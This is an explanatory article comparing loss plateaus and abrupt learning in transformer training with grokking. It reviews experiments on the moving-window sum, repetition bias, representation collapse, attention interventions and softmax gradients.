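# Loss plateaus and sudden drops in transformer training, compared with grokking

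## Two ways a loss curve can stall and then fall

A loss plateau is a stretch of training in which a neural network's error barely changes although it is not yet low. In transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, the error often stays on a plateau for thousands of steps and then quickly falls close to its final value. Researchers call this abrupt learning. In a better-known effect, grokking, a network fits its training examples early but begins to perform well on unseen examples only much later. Plotted against time, both effects look like a long wait followed by a late gain, and people often confuse the two names. The curves alone cannot show whether the same thing happens inside the network during both waits.

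### Training loss, test loss and attention

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the network receives a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss scores how far its answers are from the correct ones. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, which small change would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in that direction. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, write one step as

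$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where θ stands for the weights, L for the average loss on the batch, ∇L for its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and η for the step size. The factor 1 − λ is weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. Setting λ to zero switches it off. Most of the experiments below use Adam, a refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

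Training loss is the loss on the examples the network learns from. Test loss (or validation loss) is the same measure on examples held out of training. A large network can bring its training loss close to zero by memorising the training examples, so only the test loss shows whether it has learned something that holds for new ones. A network that does well on the training examples but badly on held-out ones has overfitted.

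Many graphs show accuracy, the share of answers that are right, which is a coarser measure than loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a network whose probability for the correct answer climbs from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test item. Its accuracy may still be zero, because a wrong answer may remain slightly more probable on each item. A gradual change in probability can therefore look like a jump in accuracy when the correct answer becomes the most probable one.

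The source of the examples also matters. A network trained on a fixed dataset sees the same examples many times and can memorise them. In online training, it gets freshly drawn examples at every step, so the loss on each batch is measured before the network has learned from it, and training loss nearly matches test loss.

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, such as words, parts of words or digits, and its attention heads carry information from one position in the sequence to another. For each position, a head computes weights that determine how much it draws on each other position. These weights are its attention pattern. To add two neighbouring numbers in a list, for instance, a head can put most of its weight on their positions. In-context learning means using examples or repetitions in the input to predict better, without changing the network's own weights. An induction head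 is an attention head that supports in-context learning by finding an earlier copy of the current token and predicting the token that followed it.

### The original grokking result

Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the word "grokking" to machine learning in *Grokking* (2022), a short paper from OpenAI. They trained a small transformer, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to fill in tables of arithmetic. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after division by 97, so 98 counts as 1. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so one divided by two is 49. With x running from 0 to 96 and y from 1 to 96, the table has 9,312 equations. They trained the network on many passes through a random half of these, 4,656 equations, and tested it on the other half. They represented each number as an arbitrary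 symbol, with no hint that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and came close to 100% only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, as in ordinary overfitting, and only then began to fall. The common practice of stopping when test loss gets worse would have ended the run long before the network learned the rule.

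Power and colleagues ran this experiment without weight decay, and for ten times their usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. The run shows that grokking can happen without weight decay. Most of their other runs did use it, and they found it very effective at reducing the amount of training data the network needed.

The delay depended heavily on training set size. On a different table, which combines rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues varied the share of equations they used for training. When that share was around 25 to 30%, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to reach 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training equations hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, the training and test curves were closer together. Grokking in these experiments thus occurred in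 a fairly narrow range of training set sizes, where the data were just about sufficient for the network to find the rule.

Zhao expresses the delay as the number of steps test accuracy takes to reach a chosen threshold, divided by the number training accuracy takes to reach the same threshold. For the division run, this ratio is roughly 1,000, though the exact figure depends on the threshold.

It is clearer that the gain came late than that it was sudden. Graphs of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis, on which steps 100,000 to 1,000,000 take up the same width as steps 10,000 to 100,000, and this makes a late rise look steeper. Measured in steps, the rise in the division run lasted several times as long as the wait before it. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) also cites earlier work by Kumar and colleagues,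 who noted that plots of loss tend to look less remarkable than plots of accuracy.

### A typical case of abrupt learning

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, also trained a transformer to fill in tables, but each table was new. The tables were seven-by-seven grids of numbers in which each entry had a 30% chance of being hidden. Each grid had a rank of at most two, meaning that every row was a mixture of the same two underlying rows, so the visible entries carried information about the hidden ones. The network trained for 50,000 steps without weight decay, using 256 newly generated grids at each step.

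The network quickly learned to copy the visible entries into its answer, and then the loss plateaued. Around step 15,000 the loss dropped sharply, although nothing in the training procedure had changed, and it ended at about 0.004. Nearly all of the improvement came from the hidden entries, whose mean squared error fell from about 0.22 on the plateau to 0.013 at the end of training. Filling every gap with zero would also give an error of 0.22, since the grid entries average zero and have a variance of 2/9. When Gopalani and colleagues examined the network at step 4,000, it had trained on about a million grids and still did no better than this on the hidden entries, the only part of the task that required calculation.

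Memorisation cannot explain this plateau, because the network never trains twice on the same collection of grids. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) also trained transformers online, on short number sequences. They note that training and test loss "essentially coincide" and plot only one of them. A coarse measure does not explain the drop in the grid experiment either, because squared error can register small improvements. If the predictions had improved slowly, the loss curve would have sloped downward.

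### What separates the two

The table shows the two patterns in their clearest form. "The drop" means the fall in test loss. In abrupt learning, training loss falls at the same time.

| | Stage | Training loss | Test loss | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt learning, online training | Before the drop | High and nearly flat | High and nearly flat | Close to none |
| | During the drop | Falls fast | Falls fast | Close to none |
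| | After the drop | Low | Low | Close to none |
| Grokking, fixed dataset | Before the drop | Near zero | High, and may rise for a long time | Large |
| | During the drop | Stays near zero | Falls | Closes |
| | After the drop | Near zero | Low | Small |

Grokking differs from abrupt learning in that the network has already fitted its training data during the plateau, and only its performance on unseen data improves late. In abrupt learning, training loss and test loss both stall at a high value and then fall together.

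A sudden drop in loss after a plateau is not always grokking, even on a fixed dataset. Gopalani and Hu describe grokking as a phenomenon of fixed datasets and contrast it with their own online setting, where there is nothing to memorise. That distinction holds for their experiments, but not for those in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*. Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on images made up of two handwritten digits and two items of clothing. If the digits matched, the network had to name the garment at the top right, and otherwise the one at the bottom left. A network that recognises clothing but picks one of the two garments at random gets 40 to 55% right, depending on the version of the task. The transformers stayed at about that level for hundreds of passes through the data, on both training and validation images. Some then improved suddenly on both at once, while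 others were still at the plateau after 1,000 passes. Hoffmann and colleagues explicitly distinguish this from grokking because no overfitting came first.

*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a harder case. Its networks are linear (they output only a weighted sum of their inputs) and the data contain random noise, so the networks cannot memorise their training sample. When data were sparse, training error plateaued, test error plateaued at a clearly higher level, and then both fell abruptly. The paper counts this as grokking because a gap between training and test error closes late and suddenly, and it concludes that memorisation is not necessary for grokking. The curves do have a gap that online training lacks, but the training error was itself stuck well above its final value during the plateau, so the run belongs with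 abrupt learning.

Jeffares and van der Schaar note that the literature has no single strict definition of grokking. They list three features that make researchers more willing to use the term, which are a longer interval between good training performance and good test performance, a steeper rise at the end, and training performance that is near perfect during the wait instead of stuck at some arbitrary level. The last feature is the distinction drawn above, and recent theoretical work mostly keeps to it. Zhao's definition requires near-perfect training accuracy first, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) describes generalisation that emerges after high training accuracy. The same paper cautions that similar learning curves can have different reasons for the delay, so calling two cases grokking is no evidence that they have the same cause. Whether a task produces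 grokking can also depend on the training setup. In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) found that stronger weight decay can make a network that would have grokked lower its training and test loss together.

### Other names for the same curves

Abrupt learning has several other names. Hoffmann and colleagues call the leap a "Eureka-moment". Barak and colleagues use "phase transitions" for long periods of seemingly no progress followed by a rapid fall in error, and reserve "grokking" for their runs on small samples. "Phase change" is also common. These terms compare training to water freezing. Zhao cautions that the comparison is loose because physical transitions become truly sharp only in a limit, such as that of a very large system, whereas a training run is finite and a steep curve alone does not establish a change of regime.

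"Emergence" is a broader term. Hoffmann and colleagues, following earlier authors, use it for a qualitative change that comes with a larger model, more data or more training steps, and reserve "phase transition" for changes that are also sharp. Much of the discussion of emergence concerns abilities that large language models have and small ones lack. This compares finished models, so it isn't direct evidence about a plateau in any one run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect the two uses. They date an ability's emergence to the point in training when the correct next token first becomes the language model's most likely one, and they describe the jump in probability around that point as abrupt learning.

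Researchers now use "grokking" for almost any late and sudden gain, especially in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts at a problem and receives a reward for the successful ones. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a language model to write programs for a family of puzzles on which it had failed in all 128 attempts per problem. They first rewarded partly correct programs, then only fully correct ones. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every check, and then its success rate rose sharply towards 100%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) also uses the word and proves a theorem about how long such a stretch of near-zero reward lasts when training mixes easier and harder problems. In both papers, the model is failing on its training problems during the plateau,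 so under the distinction above this is abrupt learning, with reward in place of loss.

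## What the model outputs and represents during the plateau

Each point on a loss curve is an average over many predictions, so while the curve is flat, the model may already get some of them right and the rest wrong in a consistent pattern. Gopalani and Hu looked for such patterns by training small transformers on tasks with known answers and recording the models' outputs and internal vectors throughout training.

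### The moving-window sum

In their main task, the moving-window sum, the model reads a list of numbers and a separator, then writes a second list of the same length. The first output is a copy of the first input. Every later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_i = (x_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 17 \quad \text{for } i \ge 2$$

For the inputs 5, 14, 9, 8, the correct outputs are 5, 2, 6, 0. The first output copies the first input. Each later output is the sum of the current input and the previous one, modulo 17, so 5 + 14 = 19 gives 2, 14 + 9 = 23 gives 6, and 9 + 8 = 17 gives 0. The experiments used longer lists of 16 random numbers between 1 and 16.

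The model has one layer with one attention head. It first turns each token and its position into a vector, the hidden state. The head then adds to each hidden state a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones. A small network processes each position separately, and a final step computes a score for every possible next token. The model outputs the token with the highest score (greedy decoding).

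Most transformers pass their attention weights through a function called softmax, which makes them positive and sum to one. Gopalani and Hu left softmax out of their main experiments because Hoffmann and colleagues had argued that it can itself cause a plateau by making gradients vanish. When Gopalani and Hu put it back, the plateau was longer, but the model behaved in the same ways.

Training used Adam with a constant step size, no weight decay, and 256 new lists at every step. The loss was cross-entropy in nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token.

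### The model learns the easy part first

During the plateau, the model copies the first output correctly and does badly on the other fifteen. This is a partial solution, and the height of the plateau follows from it. The sum of two random inputs is almost equally likely to be any of the 17 numbers from 0 to 16. A model that cannot tell which one is correct does best by giving each a probability of 1/17, at a cost of ln 17, or about 2.83 nats. The copied output costs almost nothing, so the average loss per output is

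$$\frac{1}{16}\cdot 0 + \frac{15}{16}\,\ln 17 \approx 2.66 \text{ nats}$$

Such a model would get about 12% of the outputs right, half of them by copying and half by chance. The figure of 2.66 applies only to the outputs. The training loss that Gopalani and Hu used also includes predictions of the input numbers, which are random, so the loss on each is about 2.77 nats however good the model is.

The same paper reports partial solutions in several other tasks:

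| Task | Correct output | Output during the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix sum | The running total of the list, modulo 17 | First number correct |
| Addition of two numbers with up to four digits | The digits of the sum, last digit first | Leading digit (0 or 1) correct |
| Permutation | The list, rearranged in an order that the input specifies | The right numbers in the wrong order |
| Histogram | For each number in the list, how often it occurs | Almost entirely repeats of one number |

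In the addition task, the model writes the sum backwards, so it first learns the digit it writes last, which shows that the easy part is not always at the beginning of the output. The histogram task is a weaker example of a partial solution, because with 16 numbers between 1 and 12, a model that always answered 2 would be right at about 37% of positions without counting anything. Copying or reversing a list produced only a very short plateau, with repetitive outputs and no comparable partial solution.

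The grid-filling experiment by Gopalani and colleagues is an earlier case. It used a version of BERT, a transformer that draws on the whole input, not just earlier positions. Their conference slides show a small example grid with rows (1, ?, 3), (1, −2, ?) and (−2, 4, ?). Every row is a multiple of (1, −2, 3), so the missing entries are −2, 3 and −6. A model on the plateau copies the visible numbers and puts 0, the average entry in the training grids, in all three gaps.

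Gopalani and colleagues checked that the model was copying. When they replaced the token that marks a hidden entry with a number such as 0.44, the model at step 4,000 returned almost exactly that number. It did the same on grids of unrelated random numbers, which have no pattern to complete. They then made every attention weight equal, so that each position drew equally on all the others. The plateau model's error on hidden entries stayed at 0.2236, but the fully trained model's error rose from 0.013 to 0.218, almost back to the plateau level. This suggests that only the fully trained model relied on its particular attention pattern.

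In the final model, some heads attend to entries in the same row and others to entries in the same column. Copying the final attention weights into the step-4,000 model without further training left the error on hidden entries unchanged at 0.2246, because the rest of the network could not yet use the information from those heads.

They also retrained one component at a time from random values, keeping all the others fixed at their final values. The vectors that represent numerical values and the networks that process each position separately learned without a plateau. The attention layers and the vectors that represent positions in the grid went through a plateau and a sudden drop. The position vectors had the longest plateau, which lasted until almost step 40,000. In this task, the slow components were the ones that determine which entries the model combines.

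### Repeated tokens and parallel vectors

In the moving-window sum, the model's wrong answers are far from random. It tends to write the same number again and again, and Gopalani and Hu call this repetition bias. They measure it as the share of neighbouring outputs that are equal:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{number of neighbouring pairs that match}}{n-1}$$

Here n is the number of outputs, so there are n − 1 neighbouring pairs. The output 5, 9, 9, 9 has two matching pairs out of three, so ρ = 2/3. In correct answers to the full-length task, only about 6% of neighbouring pairs match. The untrained model also rarely repeats an output, but within about 50 training steps ρ rises to about 0.8.

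The hidden states change at the same time. The cosine similarity of two of them, **h**ᵢ and **h**ⱼ, is

$$\mathrm{COS}_{i,j} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{h}_i, \mathbf{h}_j\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{h}_i\rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_j\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. Its average over all pairs of output positions, excluding the first position, quickly rises to about 0.95, which is called representation collapse. This collapse naturally accompanies repeated output tokens, because the model rescales each hidden state to a standard size before scoring the possible tokens. Hidden states that differ only in length therefore get the same scores and produce the same token. The first position, where the model copies correctly, is not part of the collapse.

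Gopalani and Hu traced the collapse to the attention layer. The vectors entering the layer remain distinct and keep roughly the same length, but the vectors leaving it become much longer and almost parallel. The layer adds its result to the incoming vector, so that result must be large and nearly the same at every position, outweighing the differences between the incoming vectors. In models with up to six layers, the collapse was milder in the early layers and almost complete in the last.

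Between steps 50 and 150, repetition and similarity were both falling while the loss barely moved. They therefore work as progress measures, quantities that change gradually inside the model while the loss looks flat. Both also peaked lower when the experimenters strengthened attention to the correct inputs. In the permutation task, repetition had declined by step 100, and the model began to output its partial solution, the right numbers in the wrong order, only after that.

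### Where the repetition might come from

The model may be picking up repeats within each correct answer and exaggerating them. Gopalani and Hu tested this idea with prefix sums (running totals). No input is 0, so two neighbouring outputs are never equal. A model trained on this task did not develop many consecutive repeats, but early in training it still used only a few different numbers in each answer.

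To measure this, they computed the entropy of each output sequence,

$$-\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

where p_v is the share of outputs equal to v. A sequence that alternates between two numbers has no consecutive repeats, but its entropy is only 0.69, compared with 2.77 for sixteen different numbers. Early in training, the entropy of the model's outputs fell far below that of the correct answers, and the similarity between hidden states reached about 0.8.

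The result shows that the model's repetition does not require consecutive repeats in the data. The data could still contribute in other ways, since nearly all correct prefix sums contain some number more than once. The data also seem to affect the form of the repetition, because the model largely avoided the one kind that never occurred in training.

A second test used the task REPEAT, in which every output equals the first input, so a list beginning with 5 requires 5, 5, 5 and so on. The loss fell with no noticeable plateau, although accuracy stalled briefly. A single training step raised the average similarity between hidden states to about 0.5. Early in training, more than 90% of the model's outputs matched its own first output, even when that output was wrong. Variants with two or four blocks of repeated numbers also had no loss plateau.

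Repetitive sequences are thus easy for a transformer to learn, and Gopalani and Hu call this "likely the reason" for repetition bias. But the experiment shows only how fast a model learns repetition when repetition is correct, so it doesn't explain why a model repeats itself when that is wrong. Gopalani and Hu leave the cause as an open question in their closing discussion. The REPEAT results also show that similar hidden states do not by themselves produce a loss plateau.

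A simpler explanation is that a model that has not yet learned which inputs matter may give nearly the same probabilities at every position. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, however small its lead, so the model would output the same token repeatedly. In the prefix-sum task, a model that had also learned that neighbouring tokens differ could switch between a few high-probability tokens. The model could therefore repeat tokens without having any special preference for repetition. The two tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

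### The same signs in language models

In real text, some tokens are far more common than others, so the best guess without any context is a common token. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five language models with 124 million weights each and had them complete 100 passages at many points in training. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the completions contained the phrase "of the first", and 71.1% contained it at least twice. Around that time, the models' predictions were closest to predictions based on single-token frequencies. They later came closest to predictions based on the frequencies of two-token sequences, then three, four and five.

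*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already reported the early frequency stage in four kinds of model. The effect was strongest in models built on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. Predicting by frequency is a partial solution for real text, and it isn't specific to transformers. It fits the uninformed-guess account well, but it can't show whether that account is right for the moving-window sum, where all 17 answers are almost equally common.

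*Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (Guan and Huang, 2023) describes the early stage as a bias towards repetition. Guan and Huang trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on 1,000 passages of 512 tokens each. At first, about 90% of the tokens it predicted had already appeared in the passage, and this share fell as training went on. This measure does not distinguish copying from a preference for common words, because common words will usually have appeared already in a long passage. Guan and Huang do not identify the source of the bias, but suggest the architecture, the loss and token-by-token generation as possible causes.

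Gopalani and Hu measured the similarity of hidden states in Pythia and OLMo-2, two families of open language models whose developers released copies saved during training. They gave each model 100 questions from a public test set, let it generate eight tokens per question and compared the last-layer hidden states. In Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, the average similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps. Many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In the OLMo-2 model with 7 billion weights, similarity was about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest copy available, and about 0.43 at step 600. The similarities were much the same when the models picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, so greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, did not cause the high similarity.

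Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They took the last hidden state from each of thousands of texts and estimated how many independent directions these vectors spread over. In both model families, this number fell quickly at the start of training, while the developers were still raising the step size, and then rose again. During the fall, the models' outputs were repetitive and unrelated to the prompt. For a simplified linear model, the researchers also derived that gradient descent learns the representations of frequent tokens first, which supports the frequency account. They describe their findings on full-size models as mainly correlational.

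The loss of these language models did not plateau at that stage. Li, Agrawal and colleagues note that it fell almost steadily throughout, including during the collapse. The evidence from language models shows that repetition and collapse also occur outside toy tasks, but it does not link them to plateaus there.

### Rank collapse in untrained networks

Representation collapse resembles rank collapse, an older finding about deep transformers before any training. Attention replaces each position's vector with a weighted average over positions, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. If they all become identical, the matrix that has them as rows has rank one. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) showed that this happens extremely fast with depth in networks made only of attention layers. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, counteract it. With skip connections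 removed, the vectors in BERT and two related models rapidly converged.

Rank collapse can stop a network from learning. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, showed that it causes vanishing gradients in the query and key weights, which determine the attention pattern. As a remedy, they proposed scaling the network's branches according to its depth. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (2025) likewise finds that models that start out collapsed fail to train, and that sufficiently strong skip connections prevent the collapse.

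The collapse in the moving-window sum differs from rank collapse, which is a problem of deep networks with softmax attention. The moving-window collapse occurs in a one-layer network without softmax. Training produces it within about 50 steps, and further training removes it.

In larger models, some similarity exists before training. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random tokens to untrained networks modelled on GPT-2. With 12 layers, the final hidden states of different sequences had an average similarity of 0.46. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, caused this similarity, and attention amplified it. The result fits the Pythia measurements, where similarity before training was already 0.4 or more. Early training in deep language models thus strengthens a similarity that already partly exists, while in the one-layer model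 it creates nearly all of it. The untrained models also predicted some tokens more often than others, depending on their random starting weights, but even in a model with 1.2 billion weights the most frequently predicted token made up at most about 10% of predictions.

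## Testing whether slow attention learning causes the plateau

To solve the moving-window sum, the model must attend to the two inputs it has to add and ignore the rest. Gopalani and Hu suspected that this attention pattern is the part of the task the model learns slowly. They measured how close the model's attention was to the correct pattern throughout training, then altered the attention by hand to see whether the plateau changed.

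### The attention progress measure

In their main model, which has no softmax, the attention score that position i gives to token j is a plain product:

$$A_{ij} = \mathbf{h}_j^\top W_K^\top W_Q\, \mathbf{h}_i$$

Here **h** stands for the hidden states entering the attention layer, and W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights. The value weights W_V and the output weights W_O determine what information the head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

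The task needs one score for the first output, which is a copy, and two for each later output, which is a sum. If Ω is the set of position pairs for these scores, the attention progress measure is the share of all attention that falls on them:

$$\text{APM} = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\Omega} |A_{ij}|}{\sum_{(i,j)} |A_{ij}|}$$

The formula uses absolute values because scores without softmax can be negative. Suppose a position gives scores of 0.6 and −0.3 to the two inputs it needs, and the absolute values of its other scores add up to 0.6. The two inputs' share is then 0.9/1.5, or 0.6.

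The sixteen positions that produce the outputs have 392 scores in total, and the task needs 31 of them. If all the scores were equally large, the measure would be about 0.08. During training it rose steadily from near 0 to near 0.8. Much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved.

To compute this measure, someone must already know the correct pattern. Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) note in *The emergence of sparse attention* that measures based on a model's inner workings can typically be worked out only after the ability has appeared. The measure's rise is also only a correlation. An improvement in some other part of the network might both improve attention and end the plateau.

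### Strengthening and weakening the correct scores

Gopalani and Hu therefore multiplied the scores in Ω by a constant c from a chosen training step onwards, for every output except the first. Attention shifts towards the correct inputs if c is above 1 and away from them if c is below 1. If all scores were initially equally large, c = 10 would raise the correct share from 0.08 to about 0.45, and c = 0.2 would cut it to about 0.02.

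With c = 10 from the first step, the model learned the task sooner and repeated itself less. The average similarity between hidden states peaked at about 0.6, compared with 0.95 in normal training, and stayed near its peak very briefly. When Gopalani and Hu first applied the same factor at step 25, 50 or 75, similarity dropped immediately. Repetition then fell and the model went on to solve the task.

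Weakening the correct scores from the start, with c = 0.5 or 0.2, made the model take much longer to learn the task. Its hidden states stayed collapsed for longer, and it kept repeating itself throughout the longer plateau.

The multiplier redirects attention and also enlarges the gradient that flows back through the scores in Ω, so the query and key weights learn more from the correct positions. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of immediately better attention from the benefit of learning attention faster, though both work through the attention pattern.

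Similar interventions have worked on other tasks and models. Baherwani and colleagues added a bonus to the correct scores in a different synthetic task, and their model learned smoothly and almost at once. In a 2020 experiment cited by Hoffmann and colleagues, Deshpande and Narasimhan sped up BERT's training by biasing its attention towards patterns chosen in advance.

### Supplying one finished part of the network

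In another set of experiments, Gopalani and Hu froze parts of a fully trained model and retrained the rest from random values. If slow attention learning causes the plateau, the plateau should disappear when the frozen part is attention and remain when it is some other part.

The attention scores depend on the query and key weights and on the embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token and its position. To supply the correct attention pattern, the experimenters had to freeze all of these, along with the step that rescales the vectors before attention. They did this once with the value and output weights trainable and once with those weights frozen too.

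| Frozen at its final state | Loss plateau | Repetition and collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal training) | Long | Strong; similarity reaches about 0.95 |
| Embeddings, query and key weights | None to speak of | Little repetition; similarity reaches about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | None to speak of; learning slightly faster still | Little repetition; similarity reaches about 0.15 |
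| Feed-forward network | Long | Strong |
| Embeddings and final scoring step | Long | Strong |

The two successful runs had finished embeddings as well as finished attention weights, but the last row shows that finished embeddings alone did not remove the plateau. The difference between 0.45 and 0.15 shows that, besides the attention pattern, the value and output weights contribute to collapse while they are being trained.

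These results are stronger evidence than the rising progress measure because the experimenters chose what to change. They kept the task and training procedure the same. The plateau moved in the predicted direction when they pushed attention either way, while supplying a different part of the network made little difference. This pattern is hard to explain if attention merely improves alongside the real cause.

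Trained attention helps only if the layers that use it can also learn. It did nothing in the grid-filling transplant by Gopalani and colleagues, where those layers were left untrained. In the moving-window sum, the later layers were trained and learned quickly. Attention is therefore the part of the solution that is slow to learn, although the other layers must learn their part too.

Better attention reduces collapse, but the experiments did not test whether reducing collapse directly would make attention improve faster, so the effect may also run in the other direction. They also do not explain why the model takes so long to find the correct attention pattern, which Gopalani and Hu list as an open question. Multiplying the right attention scores by ten gives the model a large hint about the answer, which can remove the difficulty without showing what caused it.

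### Small gradients behind softmax

Two years earlier, Hoffmann and colleagues had also concluded that their transformers were slow to learn the attention pattern the task required, and they attributed the slowness to softmax.

Call the scores at one position d₁, d₂ and so on, and the weights that softmax produces from them s₁, s₂ and so on. The derivatives of softmax are

$$\frac{\partial s_i}{\partial d_i} = s_i(1-s_i), \qquad \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial d_j} = -\,s_i s_j \quad (i \neq j)$$

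The head's result is the weighted sum z = Σ sⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the information from token j. Combining the two gives the effect of one score on that result:

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial d_j} = s_j\,(v_j - z)$$

The gradient for the query and key weights passes through this expression. If token j has only 1% of the attention, the factor sⱼ shrinks its learning signal to a hundredth, so the model gets little information about whether it should attend to j more. When one token has nearly all the attention, z is almost equal to that token's v, and the signal is again close to zero. The gradient for the value weights doesn't pass through the softmax derivative, so they can keep learning normally.

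The evidence comes mainly from the image task described earlier, in which two digits determine which of two garments is the correct answer. Hoffmann and colleagues first showed that a simple linear classifier could identify each digit from the stuck networks' hidden states in every layer, but could not identify the correct garment. The networks therefore had the necessary information but had failed to combine it. A stuck network attended to the garments and gave the digits small, even attention weights, a pattern the researchers call local uniform attention. In its first layer, the gradients for the query and key weights were roughly three to ten times smaller than those for the value weights.

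If softmax was slowing the learning of these weights, sharper attention should help. Softmax divides all scores by a number called the temperature, and a lower temperature increases the differences between them. The default in these networks was 8. Hoffmann and colleagues tried a constant temperature of 1/3 and a schedule they call Heat Treatment, which starts at 1/3 and rises to 8 during the first half of training. They also tried NormSoftmax, an existing method that divides the scores by their standard deviation whenever this is smaller than the default temperature. This spreads apart scores that are nearly equal.

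| Change | Runs that learned the task | Average pass through the data at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 10 | 207 |
| Ten times the weight decay | 5 of 10 | 178 |
| Gradients of query, key and value weights scaled to equal size | 10 of 10 | 119 |
| Heat Treatment | 10 of 10 | 74 |
| Temperature of 1/3 throughout | 10 of 10 | 67 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 |

The averages cover only the successful runs. Temperatures above the default gave worse results, with 3 and 6 successes out of 10 at the two settings tested. The changes that sharpened attention also narrowed the gap between the gradients, as the explanation predicts.

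In a harder version of the task, a digit and a garment could swap places within each row, so the network could not rely on fixed positions. None of four default runs learned this version, and scaling the gradients to equal size didn't help, but three of four runs with NormSoftmax succeeded. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute this to a second imbalance, within the gradient for the key weights. Most of that gradient came from the garments, and scaling it up doesn't increase the digits' share.

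NormSoftmax did not help in another variant, where the network had to decide whether both digits belonged to the same group, {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Every run failed with or without it. On the original task, all the default networks did eventually learn, within 3,000 passes through the data, which is consistent with gradients that are small but not zero.

### A plateau without softmax

The moving-window experiments test whether softmax is necessary for the plateau. With plain scores, the effect of a score on the head's result is just vⱼ, without the factor sⱼ, so a token does not lose its learning signal just because its score is low. Gopalani and Hu's model without softmax still had a plateau, and restoring softmax made it longer.

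Softmax can therefore prolong a plateau, but a transformer can also plateau without it. Both papers identify the attention pattern as the bottleneck, but they give different reasons why the model learns it slowly. Softmax may still be the main reason in the image task, where the experimenters adjusted it but did not remove it. It cannot fully explain the plateau in the moving-window sum task.

### Attention may have to wait for the layers after it

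*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) offers a more recent proposal that does not depend on the shape of softmax. It studies a one-head transformer trained to detect whether a string contains a particular symbol, unknown at the start of training. The head combines the symbols into one vector, which an output layer turns into an answer. If the output layer treats all symbols alike, shifting attention from one to another does not change the answer, so the gradient on attention is zero. Attention can learn which symbol matters only after the output layer has begun to distinguish that symbol from the others.

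When the output layer and attention were trained together with 50 symbols, the output layer changed first. Attention began to shift at about step 31, and the shift was nearly complete by step 127. Han and Ghoshdastidar then trained the two parts separately. Taking one step on the output layer, then one large step on attention, and then training the output layer further gave an average accuracy of 100% over 50 runs. Taking the attention step first and then training the output layer gave 76%. They also proved that this attention-first order must fail for at least one target symbol if attention starts uniform.

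Zucchet and colleagues derived the same order for a simplified attention model in which only one token in a long sequence matters. Attention starts evenly spread and gets no useful signal until the weights that process the tokens have partly aligned with the correct rule. Those weights also learn slowly at first, because the relevant token makes up only a small part of their input.

Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that this dependence may help explain abrupt learning, but their results include an exception. When a network with four heads had to detect two symbols together, training attention alone gave 94% accuracy, slightly better than the 93% from the three-stage order. They suspect that some heads start with output weights that happen to favour a target symbol, which would give their attention a useful signal immediately. If so, the order may matter most in small networks.

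The freezing experiments do not rule out the idea that late learning elsewhere in the model delays attention. The plateau remained when training started with a finished feed-forward network, which should have given attention a useful signal from the beginning. But the embeddings and value weights in that run were still random, so the finished network received vectors it could not use. The grid-filling experiment by Gopalani and colleagues has the same problem. They retrained the attention layers with everything else finished and still saw a plateau, but those layers include the value weights. A more direct test would freeze everything except the query and key weights in its final state. If the plateau remained, late learning elsewhere in the model could not be what delays attention.

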